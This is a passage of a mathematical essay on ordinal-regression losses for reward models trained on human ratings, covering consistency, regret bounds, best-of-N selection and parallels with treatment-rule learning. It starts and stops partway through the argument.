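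Another option is to treat the ratings as numbers, predict a single number β, and round it to the nearest rating. Least absolute deviation minimises the average of |y − β|, so its best β is the median rating. Pedregosa and colleagues prove that this method is consistent for absolute error on a scale of any length, extending an earlier proof for three ratings. Least squares minimises the average of (y − β)², so its best β is the mean rating, and rounding the mean gives the label with the lowest expected squared error. A developer who wants a score instead of a label can skip the rounding.

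### The most common rating, and other costs

The immediate-threshold loss includes only the thresholds next to the observed rating. For a 4 on a five-point scale, these are "above 3?" and "above 4?". Chu and Keerthi use this loss with the hinge in the version of their support vector ordinal regression that did better on zero-one error. Pedregosa and colleagues prove that, under the same condition on φ, the loss is consistent for zero-one error, which is minimized by predicting the most common rating.

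The constraint on the order of the outputs is essential here, because the best separate answers for response B, "at most 1" and "above 4", contradict each other. Under the constraint, the best choice is to make all four outputs equal. With the logistic loss, each equals log(0.45/0.55), or −0.20, so the predicted rating is 5, which is the most common rating.

These outputs do not determine the distribution. A response with ratings split roughly 13%, 16%, 19%, 23% and 29% across the scale would have the same four outputs under the immediate-threshold logistic loss, although far fewer of its raters think it worthless.

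Both losses are special cases of the generalised all-threshold loss, which multiplies φ at each threshold by the weight from Li and Lin's reduction. Pedregosa and colleagues prove that the generalised loss is consistent for its own cost, again if and only if φ is differentiable at zero with a negative slope.

Their proof uses Lagrange multipliers, but the central idea can be explained without them. For one response, let a_k be the average weight at threshold k from raters for whom "at most k" is correct, and b_k the average from those for whom "above k" is correct. The expected loss is the sum over k of a_k φ(α_k) + b_k φ(−α_k). The expected cost of predicting r is the sum of a_k over thresholds below r plus the sum of b_k over the rest.

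Suppose the outputs with the lowest expected loss predict r, but a higher rating r\* has a lower expected cost. The outputs at thresholds r to r\*−1 are then zero or positive. Since r costs more than r\*, the b_k at these thresholds add up to more than the a_k. At an output of zero, the slope of the expected loss at threshold k is (a_k − b_k)φ′(0), and because φ′(0) is negative, the slopes sum to a positive number. By convexity, the slopes are at least as large at outputs above zero. Lowering all these outputs together by a small enough amount keeps the outputs in order, since the output just before them is negative. It also reduces the expected loss, which contradicts the assumption that the loss was already at its lowest. A symmetric argument rules out a lower r\*.

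The published theorem assumes that a cost depends only on the distance between the predicted and true ratings, though the paper conjectures that the result holds for all V-shaped costs. The argument above does not use this symmetry, so it also works for asymmetric costs such as those in Lin's film example, where overestimating a rating is worse than underestimating it.

For squared error, a_k − b_k equals 2k + 1 − 2 × (mean rating). The best answer is therefore "above k" whenever the mean is more than k + ½, and counting these answers gives the mean rounded to the nearest rating.

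| Loss | Target error | What the best outputs recover | Label for A | Label for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-threshold, hinge | Absolute | Which side of one half each u_k is on | 4 | 5 |
| All-threshold, squared or squared hinge | Absolute | 2u_k − 1, hence the whole distribution | 4 | 5 |
| All-threshold, logistic | Absolute | Log-odds of u_k, hence the whole distribution | 4 | 5 |
| All-threshold, exponential | Absolute | Half the log-odds of u_k, hence the whole distribution | 4 | 5 |
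| Ordered logit | Absolute | Log-odds of u_k, hence the whole distribution | 4 | 5 |
| Least absolute deviation | Absolute | Median rating | 4 | 5 |
| Immediate-threshold | Zero-one | Most common rating | 4 | 5 |
| Least squares | Squared | Mean rating | 4 | 3 |
| Generalised all-threshold, squared-error weights | Squared | Mean rating, rounded | 4 | 3 |

A perfectly trained model thus labels B higher than A under every loss in the table except the two for squared error. More data or a bigger network wouldn't change that, because 5 is both the median and the most common of B's ratings. With the logistic loss, the model's outputs also show that 45% of raters would give B a 1, but the predicted label doesn't include this information.

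### From excess loss to label regret

Pedregosa and colleagues also limit the rating error that a small excess in the all-threshold loss can cause, by extending the bound of Bartlett and colleagues for binary labels. Both bounds use the function

γ(θ) = φ(0) − (the lowest expected binary loss when the majority's share is (1 + θ)/2),

which measures how much the best output improves on an output of zero.

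Suppose α_k has the wrong sign. The expected loss at that threshold is convex and has its minimum on the other side of zero, so at α_k it must be at least φ(0). The excess loss there is then at least γ(|2u_k − 1|). The label regret is the sum of |2u_k − 1| over the same thresholds. Since γ is convex, its value at an average is at most the average of its values, and averaging over all K−1 thresholds gives

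γ(label regret/(K−1)) ≤ excess loss/(K−1).

For the logistic loss, Zhang shows that the excess loss at a threshold is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the true u_k and the model's estimate of it. This divergence is at least twice the squared difference between the two. An output of zero corresponds to an estimate of one half, which differs from the majority's share by θ/2, so γ(θ) is at least 2(θ/2)² = θ²/2. Substituting this into the inequality gives

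(label regret)²/(2(K−1)²) ≤ excess loss/(K−1),

and therefore

label regret ≤ √(2(K−1) × excess loss).

On a five-point scale, a model whose logistic loss is within 0.02 of the lowest achievable has a label regret of at most √0.16 = 0.4 rating points. This figure follows from the paper's general theorem. The paper's worked example would give 0.8 because it doesn't divide the excess loss by K−1. The bound holds for a single response and for averages over all responses.

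A label regret of only 0.4 can go with a very large change in the predicted label. If a model outputs zero at all four thresholds for response B, its excess logistic loss is almost exactly 0.02, and it predicts a 1 instead of a 5. Its label regret is then 0.4, so the bound can hardly be improved. The regret is small only because raters are so divided that a 1 is nearly as good a guess as a 5.

The hinge loss has γ(θ) = θ, so its label regret is at most its excess loss, or 0.02 in the same example. The squared hinge loss has γ(θ) = θ², which gives a bound of about 0.28. These numbers are not strictly comparable, because the losses have different scales and an excess of 0.02 may be harder to reach with one than with another. Still, the hinge bound shrinks in proportion to the excess loss, while the logistic bound shrinks only with the square root of the excess loss. *Linear-Core Surrogates*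 (2026) presents losses for classification and structured prediction that are smooth and still have linear rates.

### Why the bound fails for ordered logit

The same bound does not hold for ordered logit, even though it has the same best outputs as the all-threshold logistic loss. Pedregosa and colleagues give a counterexample on a three-point scale. Raters give a 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 1 − 2ε, 1.5ε and 0.5ε, where ε is small, and the model outputs −0.1 and −0.05. Nearly all raters give a 1, but both outputs are negative, so the model predicts a 3 and the label regret is 2 − 5ε.

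As ε approaches zero, the regret approaches 2, while the excess loss approaches log(1 + e^0.1), or about 0.74. If the logistic bound held, the regret would be at most √(2 × 2 × 0.74), or about 1.73. The bound fails because the ordered logit loss for a rating of 1 depends only on the first output, so the second wrong answer adds a point to the rating error without adding to the loss. Under the all-threshold loss, the second wrong answer would add 0.72, raising the excess loss to 1.46 and the bound to 2.4.

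The authors report that they could not derive an excess-risk bound for ordered logit, but a weaker one does follow from Zhang's inequality. The excess loss of ordered logit is the KL divergence between the true rating shares and the model's. Merging the ratings into two groups, "at most k" and "above k", can only reduce this divergence, so the error in each estimated u_k is at most √(excess loss/2). If an output has the wrong sign, the estimate is on the wrong side of one half, and |2u_k − 1| is at most twice the error. Adding up the thresholds gives

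label regret ≤ (K−1) × √(2 × excess loss),

which is 0.8 on a five-point scale with an excess loss of 0.02. Ordered logit therefore has a guarantee as well, but on a five-point scale it is only half as tight as the one for the all-threshold logistic loss.

### A small test against least squares

Pedregosa and colleagues tested one loss that their theory had suggested, the generalised all-threshold loss with squared-error weights and the hinge as φ. They compared it with least squares on nine of Chu and Keerthi's datasets, with the labels cut into five levels. The datasets had 185 to 4,000 examples and 6 to 60 features. Both methods used unregularised linear models, and the researchers averaged the held-out squared error over 20 folds.

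The new loss had the lower error on seven of the nine datasets, but the differences were small, and they were statistically significant on only three. One likely explanation for the advantage is that the new method fitted its thresholds to the data, whereas least squares with rounding fixes them halfway between the labels. Consistency cannot explain it, since both losses are consistent for squared error.

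The consistency proofs also don't cover the models in this test, because each had a single score and one set of thresholds for all examples. Yamasaki and Tanaka (2024) point out in *Remarks on Loss Function of Threshold Method for Ordinal Regression Problem* that most methods of that kind are not Fisher consistent.

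## From predicted ratings to the choice of the best response

With free thresholds and a loss that is consistent for absolute error, an ideally trained model labels every response with its median rating. Best-of-N then returns one of the candidates with the highest label. Even when every label is correct, that candidate's mean rating can be well below the best available, because the median only loosely constrains the mean.

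### How loosely the median fixes the mean

Suppose a response has a median rating of m on a five-point scale. Its mean is lowest if almost half of the raters give it a 1 and the rest give it m, and highest if about half give it m and the rest give it a 5. The mean can therefore be anywhere from (m + 1)/2 to (m + 5)/2.

| Median rating | Lowest possible mean | Highest possible mean |
|---|---|---|
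| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 |

Two responses labelled 4 can differ by almost two points in mean rating, as C and D do. When the labels differ, the response with the higher label can still have the lower mean. A response that 51% of people rate 3 and 49% rate 5 is labelled 3 and has a mean of 3.98. One that 51% rate 5 and 49% rate 1 has a mean of only 3.04, but it is chosen over the first because its label is 5. A higher label guarantees a higher mean only when the two labels are 5 and 1.

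A model with squared-error weights predicts the rounded mean rating. Rounding cannot reverse the order of two means, but it can produce ties, so the model may return a response whose mean is up to one point below that of the best candidate.

Ties reduce accuracy in practice. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, prompted language models to rate single responses from 1 to 9 and recorded the probability of each rating. They summarised these probabilities in several ways and checked how often each summary scored the better response higher in the 2,985 pairs of RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. They counted a tie as half a correct answer.

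| Summary of the ratings | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable rating | 84.0% | 72.2% |
| Median | 84.6% | 73.6% |
| Rounded mean | 85.2% | 75.0% |
| Mean | 88.0% | 79.3% |

Most of the gain from replacing the median with the mean came from not rounding the mean. For GPT-4o, switching from the median to the rounded mean added 0.6 points, and not rounding added another 2.8. GPT-4o's medians tied in 17% of pairs, and the mean picked the better response in 70% of those ties. A 99-point scale cut the share of tied medians to 9%. *TrustJudge* (2025) likewise attributes many contradictory verdicts by AI judges to reporting only the most probable rating, which gives different distributions the same score.

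The mean has less of an advantage over the most probable rating when the distribution is narrow. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain its reasoning before rating, the spread of its ratings fell by more than half, and the mean's lead dropped from 4.0 points to 2.3. These distributions reflect one model's uncertainty, not disagreement between people, so the experiment is evidence about how to summarise a distribution, not about models trained on human ratings.

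### Recovering the mean from the thresholds

A model trained with the all-threshold logistic loss estimates every cumulative share u_k, so its outputs also determine the mean. Written in terms of these shares, the score that Peng and colleagues use is

mean rating = 1 + the sum of (1 − u_k) = K − the sum of u_k.

The formula is exact for an ideal model, and a short argument shows that it is stable for an imperfect one. The excess loss is a sum of K−1 KL divergences, each at least twice the squared error in the estimate of u_k (Pinsker's inequality), so the squared errors of the K−1 estimates add up to at most half the excess loss. The error in the mean is the sum of the K−1 errors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of a sum of K−1 terms is at most K−1 times the sum of their squares. Therefore

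error in the mean rating ≤ √((K−1) × excess loss/2).

On a five-point scale, if the excess loss is 0.02, the error is at most √0.04 = 0.2 points. Squaring both sides of this bound and averaging over responses shows that if the average excess loss is 0.02, the root-mean-square error is also at most 0.2 points.

Response B shows that the predicted mean is much less sensitive to excess loss than the label is. When all four outputs are zero, an excess loss of about 0.02 changes B's label from 5 to 1 but lowers its predicted mean only from 3.2 to 3.0. This error of 0.2 points is essentially the largest the bound allows, so the bound can hardly be improved.

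For ordered logit with free thresholds, the limit is (K−1) × √(excess loss/2), or 0.4 points in the same case. The hinge loss has no such guarantee, because its ideal outputs determine only the median.

A developer who wants the response with the largest share of top ratings can also use the logistic outputs. The estimate of that share is 1 − u_{K−1}, and its error is at most √(excess loss/2), which is 10 percentage points for an excess loss of 0.02.

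### The best of n candidates

Now suppose that a system draws n candidates from the distribution on which the model's error was measured, and returns the one with the highest predicted mean. If the model overrates the returned candidate and underrates the best one, both errors contribute to the loss. The loss in mean rating is therefore at most twice the largest error among the n candidates. The square of the largest error is at most the sum of all n squared errors, whose expected value is n times the mean squared error. So

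expected loss ≤ 2√n × root-mean-square error.

With an error of 0.2 points and 16 candidates, the limit is 1.6 points on a scale that spans four points. To lower this limit to 0.2 points, the developer would need to reduce the excess logistic loss by a factor of 64, to about 0.0003.

This is a special case of an inequality from medical statistics. *Performance Guarantees for Individualized Treatment Rules* (Qian and Murphy, 2011) considers a trial that randomly assigns each patient one of several treatments, each with a probability of at least 1/S. If a rule then recommends the treatment with the highest predicted outcome, its average outcome falls short of the best possible by at most 2√S times the root-mean-square error of the predicted means. When the treatments are n equally likely candidates, S equals n. The factor 2√n can be reduced to √(2n), because a loss occurs only when the returned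 candidate and the best one are different, so their squared errors are two separate terms of the sum. This lowers the limit for 16 candidates to 1.1 points.

Qian and Murphy also prove faster rates when the best option stands out. If it always leads the runner-up by at least g points, the loss is at most 4n times the mean squared error, divided by g. For 16 candidates, a one-point lead and a root-mean-square error of 0.05, this bound is 0.16 points, compared with 0.4 for the general bound. At an error of 0.2 it is 2.56 points, which is worse than the general bound. A one-point lead is also a strong assumption for candidates that the same language model wrote for the same prompt.

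A lower prediction error does not always lead to better choices. In a toy example from Qian and Murphy, one of two treatments is better for every patient, and always choosing it produces an average outcome of 0.44. A linear model can represent this rule. But choosing treatments with the linear model that has the lowest squared error gives one patient in six the worse treatment and lowers the average outcome to 0.36. This happens because no linear model fits the true outcomes exactly, and minimizing squared error can make predictions closer overall while getting some choices wrong. Conversely, a model with badly wrong predictions can still rank the options correctly.

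### Why average accuracy protects the maximum poorly

The factor √n appears because best-of-n tends to select overrated responses. Suppose 99% of responses have a mean rating of 3.5, which the model predicts exactly. The other 1% are overrated, with a mean of 2 and a prediction of 4. The root-mean-square error is only 0.2 points. With 16 candidates, at least one is overrated for 15% of prompts, and best-of-n then always selects an overrated one, so the average loss is 0.22 points. Sampling more candidates makes the result worse, since with 100 the system returns an overrated response 63% of the time and loses 0.95 points on average.

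This example stays well below the limit of 1.1 points for 16 candidates, but other examples come closer to it. If one response in 13 is about 0.72 points worse than the rest and the model rates it slightly higher, the root-mean-square error is still 0.2, and best-of-16 loses about 0.52 points on average.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse the same problem but compare best-of-N with any fixed alternative policy (a way of generating responses) instead of with the best of the candidates drawn. They measure the reward model's error as a root mean square over the base language model's responses. Up to constants, they bound the shortfall by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks in proportion to 1/N, because a larger sample is more likely to include a response as good as the alternative policy's. The second is √N times the error and grows without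 limit as N increases. They also construct cases in which the shortfall grows as √N, up to logarithmic factors, so a better proof could not remove this term.

Choosing N well reduces the guaranteed shortfall, but even at the best N it is proportional to the error raised to the power 2/3, so cutting the reward model's error to one eighth cuts the guaranteed shortfall only to a quarter. The guarantee also depends on the coverage coefficient, which is large when the base model rarely writes the responses that the alternative policy favours. Huang and colleagues prove that no selection method can guarantee a shortfall below a quarter of the error times the square root of this coefficient.

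They propose an algorithm that matches this limit up to constants. It weights each candidate in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cut-off, gives zero weight to candidates below the cut-off, and then samples a response according to the weights. A separate parameter controls how strongly high scores count, and this caps the weight of any one response regardless of the number of candidates. In a test on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N first rose with N and then fell, while the score of the chosen answers kept rising. The new algorithm's accuracy did not fall in this way.

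### When training changes the policy

The bound for n candidates assumes that they come from the distribution on which the model's error was measured. Reinforcement learning breaks this assumption because it deliberately changes the distribution of responses. With a KL penalty of weight τ, the ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(score/τ) and rescales. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as an exponentially weighted prediction problem, in which the errors that matter are those on responses the new policy favours.

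In the example where 1% of responses are flawed, their predicted ratings are half a point higher than those of the others. With τ = 0.1, the optimised policy multiplies the odds of a flawed response by e⁵, or about 148, so flawed responses go from 1% to 60% of its output. The average predicted rating rises from 3.5 to 3.8, while the true average falls from 3.5 to 2.6. The reward model is unchanged, but its root-mean-square error is 1.55 points on the new policy's responses, compared with 0.2 on the original policy's.

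Some guarantee remains if the policy stays close to the original. If no response becomes more than c times as likely as before, the root-mean-square error grows by a factor of at most √c. In the example, c is about 60 and the error grows by the full √c. But responses that the starting model almost never wrote can become very common under the new policy, and then c is too large for the bound to be useful. Liu and colleagues write in their survey that the important question is whether the reward model remains reliable in the parts of the output space that optimisation leads to. The developer could measure this by collecting new ratings of the optimised policy's own responses, though the result might not hold after the next round of optimisation.

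### Treatment rules as a model for choosing

Qian and Murphy's approach predicts the mean outcome of each treatment and then picks the treatment with the highest mean. Outcome-weighted learning instead learns the choice directly. It treats each patient in a randomised trial as a classification example, labelled with the treatment they received. Each example is weighted by the patient's outcome divided by the probability of receiving that treatment, so patients who did well shift the classifier towards the treatment they received. A developer could use the same method to learn which of two language models should answer each prompt, from a single rated response per prompt.

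Wang (2026), in *A General Theory of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules*, studies the choice between two treatments with mean outcomes μ₁ and μ₂ for a given kind of patient. The expected loss is μ₁φ(f) + μ₂φ(−f), which is Bartlett and colleagues' expression with mean outcomes in place of the shares η and 1 − η. Wang proves that a loss is Fisher consistent for choosing the better treatment exactly when it is Fisher consistent for ordinary classification, so Bartlett and colleagues' condition on convex losses applies here too.

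Wang also bounds the loss in mean outcome in terms of the excess surrogate loss. For the hinge loss, the loss in mean outcome is at most the excess surrogate loss. For the logistic loss, Wang's formula implies a bound of √(2M × excess loss), where M is the largest possible value of μ₁ + μ₂. If the outcomes are ratings from 1 to 5, M is 10, and an excess loss of 0.02 means the mean rating can be up to 0.63 points below the best achievable. The hinge loss works here because the task, unlike best-of-N, requires only the sign of a comparison between two options.

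Chen, Fu and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Individualized Treatment Rules for Ordinal Treatments*, combine outcome weighting with the duplication used for ratings. Their treatments are ordered, like doses of a drug. Each copy of a patient's example asks "is the dose above k?" and is weighted by the patient's outcome. Counting the yes answers gives the recommended dose. They use the hinge loss for positive outcomes and a mirror image of it for negative ones, so that a bad outcome counts against the dose the patient received.

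Their theorem states that this method is Fisher consistent for the best dose under an assumption about the reward curve (the mean outcome at each dose). For every k, the doses above k must have a higher average outcome than the doses up to k exactly when the best dose is above k. Roughly, the curve has to fall at similar rates on both sides of its peak. Suppose five equally common doses have mean outcomes of 9, 10, 3, 2 and 1. Dose 2 is best, but the doses above 1 average 4, which is less than dose 1's 9, so the answer to "above 1?" is no and the method recommends dose 1.

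The weights also need some care, because the formula in the paper divides each outcome by the probability of the individual dose. This compares totals on the two sides of the threshold, which favours the side with more doses. Comparing averages requires dividing by the probability of receiving any dose on that side. For example, if the mean outcomes for doses 1 to 5 are 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6, dose 1 is best, but its total is 10 against 30 for the higher doses.

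Chen and colleagues suggest a modified duplication that avoids both problems. They answer the question "above k?" using only the patients who received dose k or k+1, so it compares neighbouring doses. The curve then only needs to fall steadily on each side of its peak. In the first example, the answers are yes, no, no, no, which gives the correct dose 2. However, each question uses less of the data, only two fifths of the patients when there are five equally common doses.

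This theorem does not carry over to reward models, even though the duplication looks the same. Chen and colleagues' problem has ordered actions and numerical outcomes. When people rate responses, the outcomes are ordered ratings, but the actions are candidate responses with no natural order, since none lies between two others as a medium dose lies between a low and a high one.

### Ordered outcomes and the default option

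Zhang, Luo and He (2026), in *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes*, study a setting closer to ratings, with two treatments and outcomes on an ordered scale. Averaging the outcomes would require assigning numbers to the categories, so they instead use the probability of strict benefit, which is the share of people who would do better with the treatment than without it. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment, so the data give only a range for this probability.

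For response A, 60% of raters would give a 4 and 40% a 5, while for response B, 45% would give a 1 and 55% a 5. Exactly 45% would rate A higher, namely those who would give B a 1. Those who would rate B higher must give B a 5 and A a 4, and if different people rated the two responses, their share could be anything from 15% to 55%. So unless the same people rate both, we can't tell which response more people prefer, even with unlimited data.

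Zhang and colleagues choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. When a benefit and its absence count equally, their rule adopts the treatment if the midpoint of the range is above one half. The rule keeps A when A is the default, because the midpoint for switching to B is 35%, and keeps B when B is the default, because the probability of benefit from switching to A is 45%. Ties count against a change, which may be reasonable for a medical treatment, but it means the rule does not give the two responses the fixed order that best-of-N needs. The mean rating provides a fixed order, but it treats the labels as evenly spaced numbers.

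A developer who thinks the spacing is wrong can assign other values to the ratings without retraining the model. If a rating of k is worth v_k, the expected value of a response is v_K minus the sum of (v_{k+1} − v_k) × u_k, and the logistic outputs provide every u_k.

### Several decisions in a row

Patients with chronic illnesses often receive a series of treatments, each of which depends on how the last one worked. *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* describes versions of outcome-weighted learning for such cases, including a backward version, which learns the final decision first and works towards the start, and a simultaneous version, which fits all the decisions together.

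Laha, Chapagain and colleagues (2025), in *On Fisher Consistency of Surrogate Losses for Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, prove that no loss in a large class of convex losses is Fisher consistent in the simultaneous version, even with only two decisions. They maximise a value instead of minimising a loss, which only changes the sign and makes their surrogates concave. The theorem covers smooth, strictly concave surrogates that treat all options alike and depend only on the differences between their scores, subject to some technical conditions.

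An extension of the exponential loss can select the wrong first treatment. Suppose that after first treatment P, the two possible second treatments lead to expected total outcomes of 9 and 1, while after Q both lead to 6. P is the better start, because the doctor can then choose the 9. This surrogate loss compares the square of √9 + √1, which is 16, with the square of √6 + √6, which is 24, and so selects Q. It gets the second decision right, but its choice of first treatment depends partly on the outcomes of second treatments that nobody should choose. Adding together a consistent loss for each stage fails in a similar way, since it compares 9 + 1 with 6 + 6.

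The theorem does not cover the hinge loss, which isn't smooth, but Laha and colleagues found a two-stage version of this loss that also fails. In two of their three numerical examples, it gave all three first-stage treatments the same score although one was clearly best. They found no concave surrogate that worked and proposed smooth non-concave ones that are consistent but harder to optimise.

Choosing among finished responses is a single decision, so this result does not affect best-of-N. It would matter if a developer trained an assistant to decide whether to ask a clarifying question and then write an answer, and tried to learn both decisions together from a rating of the whole conversation. The theorem does not apply to predicting mean outcomes and working backwards from the last step, but an error in predicting the value of that step carries over into every earlier one.

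## One score with shared thresholds: which losses still rank responses by mean rating

A typical reward model outputs one number per response, so all responses must share the same thresholds. The model learns a score g for each response and one set of thresholds θ₁ to θ_{K−1}, and its output at threshold k is α_k = θ_k − g. The age-estimation networks of Cao, Mirjalili and Raschka have this form, since their binary classifiers differ only in a constant.

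The free-threshold proofs rely on finding the best outputs for each response separately. This is impossible with shared thresholds, because moving a threshold to suit one response moves it for every other response. Pedregosa and colleagues therefore use a weaker property, consistency within a family of models. A surrogate loss has this property if every model that minimizes the surrogate risk within the family also minimizes the target risk within the family.

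### Proportional odds

Pedregosa and colleagues give a sufficient condition for the logistic losses to be consistent. Let R_k = u_k/(1 − u_k) be the odds that a rater gives a response k or lower. If the ratio R_k/R_{k+1} is the same for every response, both the all-threshold logistic loss and ordered logit are consistent within the family for absolute error. This is because the best free outputs are the log-odds, log R_k, and neighbouring outputs differ by the log of this ratio. If these differences are the same for all responses, the best free outputs already have the form θ_k − g, so sharing the thresholds does not rule them out.

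Ordered logit with shared thresholds assumes this condition, which is called proportional odds. Suppose 20% of raters give a response a 1, 30% a 2 and 50% a 3. The odds of a rating at or below the first threshold are 0.25, and at or below the second they are 1. A better response might halve both odds, to 0.125 and 0.5, which means that 11% of raters give it a 1, 22% a 2 and 67% a 3. Once the thresholds are set, one number determines a response's whole distribution of ratings. A response that 30% of raters give a 1 and 70% a 3 cannot occur in the same population, because its odds are the same at both thresholds, while the condition requires the second to be four times the first.

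Pedregosa and colleagues call the condition "very stringent". It is even more restrictive for choosing a response, because it removes most of what makes the choice difficult. Under proportional odds, a response with a higher score has a smaller u_k at every threshold, so its mean rating and share of top ratings are higher and its median is at least as high. This rules out pairs like A and B, where these summaries conflict.

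Yamasaki and Tanaka extend the positive result to the exponential loss. If the ratings follow ordered logit, the all-threshold exponential loss recovers the true scores and thresholds, each multiplied by one half. Fitting cut-offs afterwards gives the best possible labels for zero-one, absolute or squared error.

Without proportional odds, the guarantee for labels can fail. The two responses from the earlier example have medians of 3 and 5 and means of 3.98 and 3.04. A model with shared thresholds could label both correctly by giving the second response the higher score. But training with the logistic loss ranks responses by their mean, so the first response gets the higher score and at least one label is wrong. That ranking is still the right one for a developer who wants the response with the highest mean.

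### The logistic loss sorts by the mean

At threshold k, the expected logistic loss for one response is

u_k log(1 + e^(g − θ_k)) + (1 − u_k) log(1 + e^(θ_k − g)).

Its slope in g is σ(g − θ_k) − (1 − u_k). At the best score, the slopes at all the thresholds add up to zero. Since the mean rating is 1 plus the sum of the shares 1 − u_k, this gives

mean rating = 1 + the sum over k of σ(g − θ_k).

The right-hand side strictly increases from 1 to K as g goes from minus infinity to infinity, so every mean strictly between 1 and K has exactly one best score, and a higher mean gives a higher score. This holds for any fixed thresholds, so the scores rank responses by mean rating even if the thresholds fit badly and the ratings don't follow an ordered logit model at all.

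For a single rating y, the slope of the loss with respect to the score g is the model's predicted mean minus y. A 5 therefore pulls the score up by one unit more than a 4 does, and a 2 by one unit more than a 1, wherever the thresholds are. So with this loss, fitting the thresholds doesn't make the step from 4 to 5 count for more than the others in the ranking of responses. It does change the gaps between scores, which matter in reinforcement learning, so the predicted mean is a safer reward than g.

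The identity is also stable. For one response, the slope of the expected loss at any score equals the error in the predicted mean. The curvature is the sum of σ(1 − σ) over the thresholds, which is at most (K − 1)/4. A convex function whose curvature never exceeds c lies above its minimum by at least slope²/(2c), so

error in the mean rating ≤ √((K−1) × excess loss/2).

This is the same limit as with free thresholds, 0.2 points on a five-point scale for an excess loss of 0.02. But the benchmark is easier to reach, because the excess is now measured against the best model with shared thresholds. Averaging the squared errors over responses gives the same limit for the root-mean-square error, so the earlier bounds for the best of n candidates apply unchanged.

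Sharing thresholds does remove one freedom. A free-threshold model estimates each response's whole distribution, and a developer can later rank by the mean, by the top-rating share or by any other values of the ratings. With one score, every such summary rises with g, so they all give the same order, and the developer has to choose the values before training. If a rating of k is worth v_k, the right weight for the loss at threshold k is v_{k+1} − v_k. The same calculation then gives

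expected value = v₁ + the sum over k of (v_{k+1} − v_k) σ(g − θ_k),

and the score ranks responses by expected value. Equal weights rank A above B, because A has the higher mean. Putting all the weight on the last threshold ranks B first, because B has the larger share of 5s.

### Which other losses have this property

For a general binary loss φ, write t for g − θ_k. The expected loss at threshold k is

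φ(t) + u_k × [φ(−t) − φ(t)].

Suppose the bracket equals ct for some positive constant c. Adding up the thresholds then gives

the sum over k of φ(g − θ_k) + c × (K − mean rating) × g,

plus terms that do not contain g. The ratings of a response affect its best score only through their mean. The bracket is t for the logistic loss and 4t for the squared loss (1 − t)², so both qualify.

In *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness*, Patrini, Nielsen and colleagues (2016) call losses of this kind "linear-odd", meaning that φ(t) − φ(−t) is linear, and show that every such loss is a symmetric function plus a linear term. They study binary classification with noisy or missing labels. For a linear model, they prove that the labels enter the training loss only through the average of label times features, so a good estimate of that average can replace the individual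 labels. They do not discuss ratings, but the expression above applies the same decomposition to every threshold.

Linearity prevents a convex loss from putting two responses in the wrong order, but it allows ties. The double hinge, one of the losses that Patrini and colleagues list, is linear-odd but consists of straight segments with slopes −1, −½ and 0. On a three-point scale with thresholds at −1 and 1, it gives a score of 0 to every response with a mean between 1.5 and 2.5. Their "unhinged" loss, 1 − t, is worse because its best score is plus infinity for every response with a mean above the middle of the scale and minus infinity for every response with a mean below it. Strictly convex losses, such as the logistic and squared losses, rule out ties.

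For the squared loss we can solve for the score:

g = average threshold + (2 × mean rating − K − 1)/(K − 1).

Yamasaki and Tanaka proved that this score is linear in the mean rating. They conclude that, with suitable cut-offs, the score gives labels that minimize squared error for any distribution of ratings. Their result is the closest existing one to the identity for the logistic loss, but they use it to predict labels, not to rank.

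A converse also holds for scales with at least three ratings. If a smooth, strictly convex, always decreasing loss is not linear-odd, the slope of φ(−t) − φ(t) differs between some two values of t. When two thresholds lie at those distances from a response's score, moving a small share of its raters down across one threshold and the same share up across the other changes the score but not the mean. Such a loss, for example the exponential loss, can therefore give one response a lower score than another even though its mean rating is slightly higher.

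### Three responses on a three-point scale

The failures are easy to produce. Suppose the other responses in the training data have fixed the thresholds at −1 and 1, and consider three new responses.

| | Rating 1 | Rating 2 | Rating 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0% | 80% | 20% | 2.20 |
| F | 42.5% | 0% | 57.5% | 2.15 |
| G | 30% | 0% | 70% | 2.40 |

The order by mean rating is G, E, F. The table below gives the best scores under each loss. Every row except the last uses an all-threshold loss.

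| Loss | E | F | G | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.51 | 0.38 | 1.05 | G, E, F |
| Squared | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.40 | G, E, F |
| Squared hinge | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.62 | G, E, F |
| Double hinge | 0 | 0 | 0 | all tied |
| Hinge | 0 | 0 | 2 | G, then E and F tied |
| Exponential | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.42 | E, G, F |
| Ordered logit | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1.43 | G, F, E |

The hinge loss ties E and F because its expected value is piecewise linear, and the minimum generally falls at a kink. The kinks are at θ_k − 1 and θ_k + 1. A five-point scale has four thresholds, so there are at most eight possible scores, and some of 16 candidates must tie.

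The exponential loss ranks E above G although G's mean is higher by 0.2. Its best score satisfies

e^(2g) = [sum of (1 − u_k) e^(θ_k)] / [sum of u_k e^(−θ_k)].

The factor e^(−θ_k) is large at the lower threshold, so ratings of 1 count heavily against a response. They make up 30% of G's ratings and none of E's.

The squared hinge ranks these three correctly, but it can misrank others because it is not linear-odd, since φ(−t) − φ(t) is linear only for t between −1 and 1. For example, if 65% of raters gave a response a 2 and 35% gave it a 3, its mean would be 2.35 and its score 0.70, above G's 0.62.

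### Ordered logit favours divisive responses

Ordered logit makes the opposite mistake and ranks F above E. Let F_k = σ(θ_k − g) be the share of raters who, according to the model, give k or lower, with F₀ = 0 and F_K = 1. For a rating y, the slope of the ordered logit loss in g is 1 − F_y − F_{y−1}, so the best score is the one at which

the average of F_y + F_{y−1} over raters = 1.

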